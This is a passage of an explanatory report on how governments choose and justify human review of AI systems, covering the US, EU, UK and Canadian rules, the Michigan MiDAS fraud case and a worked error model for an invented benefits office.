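# Human oversight of government AI systems: choosing, running and justifying the level of review

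## What human oversight of a government AI system consists of

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to check what the system produces and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Government agencies use AI at many points between receiving a form and deciding on it. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes the range for unemployment insurance. At one end, software turns scanned paper into text. Further along, it summarises documents, flags claims as suspected fraud or drafts a preliminary decision for an official. At the far end, it decides the claim alone. An output is whatever the system produces for one case, such as a decision, draft, score, ranking or alert. Most rules on government AI require a human to oversee the outputs that matter to people's lives, but few specify what that human should do.

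A 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, produced a fairly demanding definition of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

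Because oversight is "deliberate", an agency has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in the organisation. A caseworker happening to spot a mistake does not count as oversight. Gaube and colleagues also grade effectiveness by how much it demands of the reviewer. In the simplest grade, handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to recognise a bad output that the system presents as a good one. The hardest grade, synergy, requires people to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately.

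Other sources define oversight a little differently. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), separates "meaningful" oversight, in which the person's involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) uses "oversight" for policy functions and after-the-fact review, and "control" for action in advance or in real time. The second distinction matters because control can prevent a failure, while later review mostly detects and repairs it. Policy documents generally use "oversight" for both, so an agency that has to provide oversight is choosing between the two.

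### Four choices

To set up human oversight of an AI system, an agency first chooses the reviewers. It then decides which outputs they review and how many, when and how often they review them, and what power they have to change outputs or stop the system.

A person can act before an output takes effect, while the system runs, or afterwards. Suppose an office holds a week of drafted letters and releases them only after a batch check. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, class that check with live monitoring, even though the letters may have waited a week, because the reviewer can still intervene before any letter takes effect. The same check a day after posting can improve future drafts and perhaps reopen a case, but the claimant has already received the letter. A review during the appeal period may also correct an error in time, according to *Quality Assurance Systems in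 Agency Adjudication* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS was writing about human adjudicators, but the point also applies to software.

Reviewers may check every output or only a few. ACUS considers review of every case useful where cases are few and impractical where they are many. An agency that cannot review every output can select some at random or target particular ones. In randomized review, people check a sample drawn so that every output has a known chance of selection. These chances can differ, so an agency can sample disability claims more heavily, for example, as long as it knows by how much. Choosing files that look typical is not randomized review, because each file's chance of selection is unknown. In targeted review, people check outputs flagged by a rule or score, or challenged in an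 appeal or complaint. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official, and hand over the case if necessary, when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. It warns that a system with no explicit mechanism for this handover may keep control even when it detects high uncertainty.

Cadence is how often review takes place and what triggers an extra review. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight allows for continuous monitoring, scheduled monitoring, and monitoring that depends on some other event. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) also ties human review to the entries on oversight configuration and review cadence in the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. People easily confuse cadence with volume. "We review 5% of decisions" could mean checking a few files every morning or a large batch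 every December. If review happens only in December, a fault introduced in January could go undetected for most of the year.

Oversight also includes the power to act. Many reviewers can only override the system, which means deciding to depart from what it produced. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) say the overseer should also be able to monitor the system, modify it, suspend it or end its use. One person will seldom hold all of these powers, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. Some people correct single outputs in real time, others watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system, and others enforce regulations and contracts.

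Oversight can fail when reviewers have no power to change how a system is used. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### In, on and over the loop

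Policies mostly describe these arrangements with the metaphor of a loop. The phrase "human in the loop" already referred to several different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human feedback helps to train the model.

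In current guidance, a "human in the loop" usually approves each decision before anyone acts on it, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system in real time. AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a New Zealand guide, uses the terms this way. Baum and Laux make the difference exact. In their account, a person in the loop is a gate, because no output takes effect without that person's act, and a person on the loop is a switch, because outputs take effect by default unless the person steps in to prevent or change them. For example, an official is a gate if a payment goes out only with their approval, and a switch if it goes out in an hour unless they veto it. A compulsory sign-off still counts as a gate even if it has become routine.

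"Over the loop" is the least precise of the terms. It is best used for a person who sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its overall performance, but doesn't handle individual cases. AI Forum describes a similar role, "human-in-command", in which people shape how an organisation uses and evaluates its systems over time, considering overall goals and the effect on society.

| Term | When the person acts | Outputs seen | How often | Usual power |
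|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Before each output takes effect | All | With every case | Accept, change or refuse the output |
| On the loop | While the system runs | Those that draw attention | Continuously, or on an alert | Step in, override, halt |
| Over the loop | Before operation and afterwards | Totals and samples | Periodically | Change the system or its limits |

Writers use these terms less consistently than the table does. Martin and colleagues use "human alongside the loop" for an agency that regularly sets aside a random sample of outputs for checking. Baum and Laux would class a weekly audit as a delayed form of "on the loop". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also use "on the loop" for a system that processes routine cases and flags difficult ones for a person. "On the loop" can therefore mean live monitoring, a periodic audit or targeted review,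 which differ greatly in cost and in what they find.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the "human in the loop" metaphor hides what the human does and what results from it, which lets people present a system in the best possible light. The complaint seems fair for agency policies. The phrase "a human is in the loop" covers when the person is involved, but not how long they have, whether they may refuse, or whether they look at all. A person who approves everything without judgment is in the loop but, on Baum and Laux's account, is not an overseer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this kind of approval more likely. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when the official accepts an output mainly because the machine produced it.

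### The errors to catch

In a benefits programme, a wrongful denial refuses or cuts support for someone who qualifies, and a wrongful grant pays someone who does not. Wrongful denials often hurt vulnerable people, while wrongful grants drain public funds and weaken confidence in the policy (Ho, Marcus and Ray, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, report prepared for ACUS, 2021). Some errors produce no output to review because the system never raises the case. For example, a fraud screen may miss a fraudulent claim, or, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe, an unhelpful chatbot may make applying so burdensome that eligible people drop out.

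An agency hears about some of these errors far more often than others, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that its decisions were right. People who receive a benefit by mistake have little reason to complain, and Ho and colleagues note that the rules often let only people who lost their claims appeal, so appeals rarely bring a grant under review. People who gave up before applying have no decision to contest. Even wrongful denials generate fewer appeals than they should, since many claimants lack representation or find an appeal too costly. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which cases that nobody appealed had an error rate indistinguishable from that of all cases.

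Errors also differ in how they spread. Scattered mistakes have separate causes, such as a smudged payslip in one file and an unusual household in another. A defect in the software, such as a wrongly applied income limit, produces the same error in every similar case until someone repairs it. A caseworker can also misread a rule, but that affects only the caseworker's own files. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that when automated rules fail, the cause is harder to find and the decisions are harder to contest.

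The standard example is Michigan, where an AI-driven system falsely accused thousands of people on unemployment benefits of fraud. Martin and colleagues report that some faced fines as high as $100,000, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put the state's liability from the resulting litigation at $75 million. Correcting such cases one by one does not fix the defect in the system. Someone has to notice the pattern, which normally requires looking at many cases, and this is one reason Ho and colleagues favour proper sampling.

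An agency can undo some harm, at least roughly. It can pay arrears on a benefit it wrongly stopped, though the claimant may have had a hard few months. Other harm is irreversible, such as the long-term illness and death that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban list as consequences of people wrongly losing their health care. The less an agency can undo, the stronger the case for a check before the output takes effect.

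US federal policy calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to the definition quoted by the National Law Review. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM), splits this definition into two questions, whether the output is a principal basis for the decision and whether the decision has that kind of effect.

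### An invented benefits office

To compare the choices, suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims, and officials can check the drafts. All figures below are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic, not data from a real agency.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Drafts per month | 10,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 3%, or 300 |
| Right drafts | 97%, or 9,700 |
| Six-minute check | Catches 50% of the wrong drafts reviewed |
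| Thirty-minute check | Catches 80% of the wrong drafts reviewed |
| False corrections, with either check | 1% of the right drafts reviewed |
| One reviewer's capacity | 120 review hours a month |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs under review that the reviewer notices and corrects. A false correction turns a right output into a wrong one. The office cannot ignore even a 1% rate of false corrections, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one. Time also limits review, since one reviewer can complete either 1,200 six-minute checks or 240 thirty-minute checks in a month.

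In the example, a draft is "wrong" if it reaches a result that the facts and the law do not support. Real agencies often ask for more. The Social Security Administration, for example, wants decisions that are "factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record, and policy compliant," as quoted by Ho and colleagues.

The 3% error rate may well be too low for this or any system. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of the 2022 denials in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, involved an incorrect human decision or a failure to give proper notice. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 3%, because it covers only denials and includes procedural faults, but it does suggest that human decisions are not an error-free baseline. The catch rates are the least certain assumptions. They would vary with the reviewer, the workload and the type of error, so an office would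 have to measure its own.

The office cannot tell from the total whether the 300 wrong drafts are unrelated errors or the result of a single faulty rule. The 10,000 also leaves out people who gave up before the system drafted anything.

The office has four basic arrangements to choose from, and it can combine them.

| Arrangement | What people do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Accept each output before it takes effect | Stopping individual errors before they reach anyone, above all where the harm is irreversible |
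| Real-time monitoring | Watch the system while it runs and intervene when needed, without approving each output | Halting a system that starts to go wrong |
| Randomized review | Check a sample in which every output had a known chance of selection | Estimating how often the system is wrong, including in cases that bring no complaint |
| Targeted review | Check outputs that a rule, a score, an appeal or a complaint picks out | Spending review time where errors seem likeliest, and giving people who object a remedy |

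## Finding what law and policy require

Before an agency can choose among these arrangements, it has to know which ones the law requires. Most rules on government AI define a class of systems or decisions that need human oversight and attach duties to that class. The definitions are usually detailed and the duties brief, so most of the legal work is deciding whether a system belongs to the class.

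### The US federal minimum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how US federal agencies operate, sets their minimum requirements for AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from OMB's director usually cited as M-25-21, requires agencies to adopt AI faster and apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses. It binds federal agencies, including independent regulators, but does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its high-impact rules. It gives members of the public no rights of their own. State agencies, which run many benefits programmes, have to look to state law. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building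 frameworks with human review duties.

An agency should first check whether its software counts as AI. M-25-21 leaves out systems whose behaviour comes entirely from rules that people wrote. The memorandum covers a simple statistical model that learned from past cases, but not a calculator that applies income limits typed in by a programmer, even if the calculator gets many claims wrong. The drafting system in the invented benefits office would almost certainly count as AI.

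The next step is the high-impact test. A benefits office easily meets the part about the effect of the decision. M-25-21 lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on requests for critical benefits, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. It is harder to tell whether the AI is a "principal basis" for the decision. M-25-21 does not define the phrase, and the presumption gives little help because it applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis". A footnote adds that AI can form part of a process for one of the listed purposes without meeting the test.

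For a use to be high-impact, the AI output needs to be only *a* principal basis for the decision, so other evidence can be a principal basis too. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot change the classification just by adding a reviewer. If an agency concludes that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

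For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm, with testing and "periodic human review" where feasible.
4. Train and assess the people who operate the system.
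5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

The third, fifth and sixth practices determine how much human review an agency needs, but none of them gives a number. "Suitable" oversight could mean that officials approve all 10,000 of the benefits office's monthly drafts, or that the office releases the drafts, checks a few hundred at random and handles appeals promptly. M-25-21 does not rule out either. It also sets no interval for "periodic" review, but monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context. An office that updates its software every month would struggle to show that one review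 a year meets that requirement.

Agencies have two ways to relax these practices. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires a public summary of each waiver. If an agency withholds a use from its public inventory, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each.

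Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function.

Nothing seems to have replaced M-25-21 since. The White House list of OMB memoranda showed no successor in early July 2026. In August OPM, the personnel office, still treated M-25-21 as controlling, and a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive that took effect in September refers to it, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. An executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that agencies need not reissue older documents and that the new term covers the same systems for now. The order also called for a proposed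 statutory definition within 60 days, so the scope could still change.

### Reviewing the record or ratifying the output

OPM gives the fullest official reading of "principal basis" in its August 2026 memo on hiring. It says an AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work. OPM accepts that oversight alone does not exempt a use, but argues that in this case the official's own review, rather than the output, justifies the decision. If officials in practice ratify outputs without looking at the underlying record, the use stays high-impact, even if the process includes a formal review step such as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

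OPM calls its inquiry "functional, not formal", and the memo applies it to common hiring tasks. In résumé screening, AI may find and summarise the evidence that an applicant meets the minimum qualifications. The use generally stays outside the class if the official examines the whole application, decides on that basis and cites the documents as the reason. If the official rejects an applicant and only restates the AI's rationale, the AI has supplied the justification. The output must identify the documents it relies on, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must also establish the tool's accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, with particular attention to results that would remove an applicant.

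A certifying official must also be able to trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's answers. If nobody can review how the system arrived at a score, the use stays in the class even if a person signs off on it.

OPM wrote only about hiring, but suppose the benefits office applied the same reasoning. An official who spends six minutes on a draft may read the letter, glance at the file and approve, which looks like ratification. To leave the high-impact class, officials would probably have to open the payslips and household records behind every claim and decide from those. The office would then be fully reviewing 10,000 cases a month to avoid a rule that doesn't require any particular number of reviews. It would also avoid the other minimum practices, such as the impact assessment, but an office that can't fully review every case may find it less work to accept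 the high-impact label.

OPM's reading also has limited authority. OPM consulted OMB, but its views are not official OMB determinations, and each agency remains responsible for its own determinations. Taking a tool out of the class does not remove other legal duties. Federal hiring tools, for example, must still apply veterans' preference correctly and meet the rules on job-related assessment. OPM's model wording for a determination commits the agency to revisit that determination if the tool or workflow materially changes, or if an audit finds that the review controls do not work as documented.

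### How agencies have applied the test

Agencies were already using the "principal basis" argument before OPM wrote its memo. The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of them. Agencies judged that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell into a category presumed to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Several agencies edited their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, mostly to add detail but in some cases to remove the high-impact label.

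Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag AI that affected rights or safety and would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those flagged under the old test kept an equivalent label after the test changed. Thirty-two uses lost the label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and eight gained it. More than half of the 32 lost it on the ground that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

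These figures come from the agencies themselves, and inconsistent names and identifiers make the matching imperfect. A larger problem is that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the inventory lacked some of the required information about risk measures, according to Brookings. Some agencies may have followed the practices without reporting them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

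Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is an "extremely narrow" definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it is hard to apply because high-impact AI often informs a human, and it can be difficult to tell whether the output or the human supplied the basis for the decision. She thinks the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

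Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, made a similar criticism of the OPM memo in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). He welcomed the clear instructions but warned that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. One of his examples was AI that assesses, summarises and recommends job candidates. He stressed that the label only requires sensible precautions and does not forbid a tool, a point OPM also makes.

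OPM's chief information officer, Starr, argues in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. An HR employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misuse, while the benefits go to other parts of the agency, so people "freeze". Applicants and hiring managers then wait longer, in a process that takes 87 days on average. Starr also gives an example of AI that supports a decision without being its basis. In a check of minimum qualifications, the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome, and AI that highlights the relevant lines only helps the official who considers the whole application.

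The two sides disagree partly because OPM is asking what justifies a decision, while the critics are asking what influences it. An official can cite only the résumé and still have been guided by the AI's highlights, missing a qualifying job that the tool did not mark. This reliance can also grow. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. An official who reviews independently at first may therefore be merely approving the tool's output within months.

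OPM's distinction makes sense in principle, but an agency cannot show from paperwork alone which category its use falls into. It would need evidence that its officials reach the same results from the record without the AI as they do with it. Without that evidence, treating a doubtful use as high-impact seems safer.

The label can also affect duties under an agency's own policy. An earlier DHS directive required human oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final agency decisions. The revised version requires it only for high-impact uses, MeriTalk reports. DHS still forbids its staff to deny government benefits based solely on an AI output, but its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions, within the limits of law and governmentwide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected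 that a rule that provides for its own suspension is not a rule, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems it calls "high-risk". These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Such a system can be exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. "Materially influence" is a broader test than "principal basis", and closer to the one Friedler prefers.

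The Act divides oversight between the developer and the agency. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk.

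Neither article specifies what share of outputs to review or how often to review them. An agency could comply by monitoring the system live, approving each case or combining the two, provided that the measures suit the risk and follow the developer's instructions. Because those instructions affect the agency's legal minimum, the agency should read them before it signs a contract.

The Act is far more specific about remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone may act on it. EU or national law can lift this two-person requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where authorities are most likely to use such systems.

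None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems described here, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. Some other high-risk rules start only in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An agency that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it makes sense to write them into the contract.

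The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need to rely on the last exception.

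A human signature may not be enough to keep an agency outside Article 22, following a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, whose score a lender had received before refusing a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would be treated as having only prepared the decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

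The case concerned private lending, but its reasoning could extend to a benefits office that draws strongly on another body's fraud score. The reasoning also fits the EDPS's view of officials who defer to a machine.

Checking a sample of decisions does not take the rest outside Article 22. If the benefits office releases its 10,000 drafts automatically and checks 500 afterwards, the other 9,500 claimants have still received a decision that no human took part in. The sample may be an excellent safeguard, but the office would still need a law that permits those decisions.

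### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations that define what does or does not count as meaningful. The phrase rules out token approval but leaves open how long the official must spend and what they must read.

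The Act also makes it easier for agencies to use solely automated decisions. An agency can generally make significant decisions this way if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply when a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, as decisions on many disability claims do. For ordinary claims, a UK benefits office can therefore lawfully have a person meaningfully review every case, or automate the decision and offer human intervention to claimants who ask for it. The second option costs much less, but it relies on claimants to object, and many people who are wrongly denied benefits never do.

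Canada ties human involvement to the stakes of the decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers in federal administrative decisions, so it applies even if the system only advises. The agency completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and likely to be reversible, Level III effects are high and difficult to reverse, and Level IV effects are very high and irreversible.

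The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This rule comes closer than the other general rules to telling an agency which arrangement to use, and it follows the principle that irreversible harm calls for a check beforehand. But the agency answers the questionnaire about its own system, and a small change in the answers can move a system from Level III to Level II and remove the requirement for a human decision. The directive also does not set how much time or evidence the human decision-maker needs, so an official with 200 files a day could comply and still catch very few errors.

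An agency can use the table below to find which parts of the choice its own law has already made.

| Rule | Type of oversight | Coverage | Cadence | Left to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, high-impact AI | "Suitable" oversight, periodic human review, and appeals when appropriate | No set share of outputs | "Periodic", with no interval | The arrangement, sample size and interval |
| OPM's reading, to stay outside the high-impact class in hiring | An official reviews the record and decides from it | Every determination that relies on the AI's help | With each case | Time per case, and how to prove that the review is independent |
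| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Competent people who can override and stop the system | No set share of outputs | Monitoring during use, with no interval | The arrangement and staffing, within the developer's instructions |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (same date) | Two people separately confirm the match | Every match that leads to action, subject to exceptions | Before each action | Who the two people are and how they check |
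| GDPR, Article 22 | Real human involvement, or a legal exception with safeguards | Every decision with significant effects | With each decision, unless an exception applies | How to show that the involvement is real |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards that include human intervention | Every significant decision, or those that people contest | With each decision, or on request | Which model to use, and what "meaningful" requires until regulations define it |
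| Canada's directive, Levels I and II | No direct human involvement required | No set share of outputs | Monitoring of outcomes, with no fixed interval | Whether to add approval, sampling or targeted review |
| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision | Every decision | With each decision | Time, evidence and workload per case |

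## Approving every output before it takes effect

Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision in every Level III and Level IV case. An agency may choose to do this even where no rule requires it, because having a person approve every output looks like the safest option. It is also the most expensive, and its value depends on how carefully people check the outputs when nearly all of them are right.

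### The procedure

In the benefits office, a drafted decision waits in a queue until an official picks it up. The official compares the draft with the claimant's record, which holds the application form, payslips, household details and earlier letters. They check whether the system read the right income figure, counted the right people and applied the right rule. The official then accepts the draft, changes it or writes a new decision, and signs.

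The check can fail at any step. An official may sign without opening the record, or read only the page the draft mentions. An official may also notice a mismatch and let it pass, because correcting it means extra paperwork and perhaps a conversation with a supervisor.

Every draft needs a reviewer's signature, so a shortage of reviewers delays all claimants, including the 97% whose drafts were right. Checking 10,000 drafts a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, which requires nine reviewers. With eight, the office would finish 9,600 drafts and the backlog would grow by 400 every month. The office would then have to hire, let claimants wait, or allow shorter checks, which would add no visible expense to its budget.

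### Errors that approval can and cannot stop

Approval works best on errors that a reviewer can catch by comparing the output with the record. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in UK public services, includes a near miss of this kind. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. According to the colleague who told the story, the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker hadn't read the summary.

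*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal drafting, distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, which are harder for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer can check a misquoted source against the original. But if the draft leaves out a material fact, nothing in it points to the gap, and the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. In a benefits letter, a wrong income figure is an error of commission, while failing to consider a disability supplement is an error of omission.

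Approval cannot stop some errors. Cases that produce no output never reach the reviewer. A reviewer who accepts the faulty rule the system applies will approve its results, and a reviewer with an incomplete file will approve an incorrect draft that is consistent with that file.

Michigan's false fraud accusations show the last two problems on a large scale. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, from cases that its system, known as MiDAS, had raised between October 2013 and August 2015. It published the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer had resolved 40,195 of these cases by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The system had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. (A higher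 figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, came from an early review of only some of the cases.)

The cases with human involvement had an error rate of 44%, compared with 85% for the others, but investigators had still taken part in nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later withdrew. The difference between the two rates can't be read as the effect of human review, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start and the figures leave out anyone an investigator cleared, since they include only cases that ended in a penalty. Investigators may have caught none of the false accusations if 44% of the cases referred to them were wrong at the start, or about 86% of them if 85% were wrong and investigators cleared no real fraud.

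The reasons for the reversals are more useful. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim release from the same agency, covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $400 every week, including the weeks on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who followed it would have confirmed the false finding, however carefully they read the file.

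In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5% the evidence arrived after the decision. Together these three causes account for more than nine in ten reversals. Comparing the finding with the file would probably have caught few of these cases, while a phone call to the claimant or the employer might have caught many more.

The agency says that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed wage-averaging cases whenever the employer failed to supply weekly figures. MiDAS is now obsolete, but its main defect was a method of calculation that the agency itself had accepted. A language model that learned from an agency's old decisions could pick up such a method, and officials trained on the same decisions would see nothing odd in it.

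*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a similar risk in Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers who decide whether people qualify for benefits. The caseworkers have the final say, but they may over-rely on Avola because they see it as software that "implements the law". If they miss an error, the safeguard fails and an eligible person may lose the benefit. This scenario comes from a risk analysis, not a recorded case, though Michigan's investigators seem to have been in much the same position.

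### How many errors remain

The number of errors left after full approval depends on four quantities. Let N be the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, c the catch rate and w the false-correction rate. Before review, Ne outputs are wrong and N(1 − e) are right. Reviewers miss a share 1 − c of the wrong ones, which leaves Ne(1 − c) errors. They also turn a share w of the right ones into wrong ones, which adds N(1 − e)w. The total is:

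errors left = N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w]

For the six-minute check, this gives 10,000 × [0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.01], or 247 errors, of which 150 were missed and 97 are new. The thirty-minute check wrongly changes correct outputs at the same rate but catches 80% of errors.

| Check | Hours a month | Reviewers | Wrong drafts missed | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
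| None | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Six minutes | 1,000 | 9 | 150 | 97 | 247 |
| Thirty minutes | 5,000 | 42 | 60 | 97 | 157 |

The six-minute check catches half of the wrong drafts, but reviewers also introduce 97 errors, so the number of wrong decisions falls by only 53, less than a fifth. Each error removed takes about 19 hours of review. Extending the check to thirty minutes takes 4,000 more hours and removes another 90 errors, at about 44 hours each. Even if reviewers caught every wrong draft, 97 wrong decisions would remain unless they also made fewer false corrections.

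Review reduces the total only if the errors it catches outnumber the errors it creates, so ec must be greater than (1 − e)w. Dividing both sides by e gives:

c > w(1 − e)/e

With 3% of drafts wrong, (1 − e)/e is 97/3, or about 32, so review reduces wrong decisions only if the catch rate is more than about 32 times the false-correction rate. With false corrections at 1%, reviewers who catch fewer than about 32% of the wrong drafts make the office's decisions worse overall. If false corrections rose to 2%, the six-minute check would leave 344 wrong decisions, more than the office would have without review.

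This threshold rises as the system improves. The next table keeps both checks as they are and changes only the share of wrong drafts.

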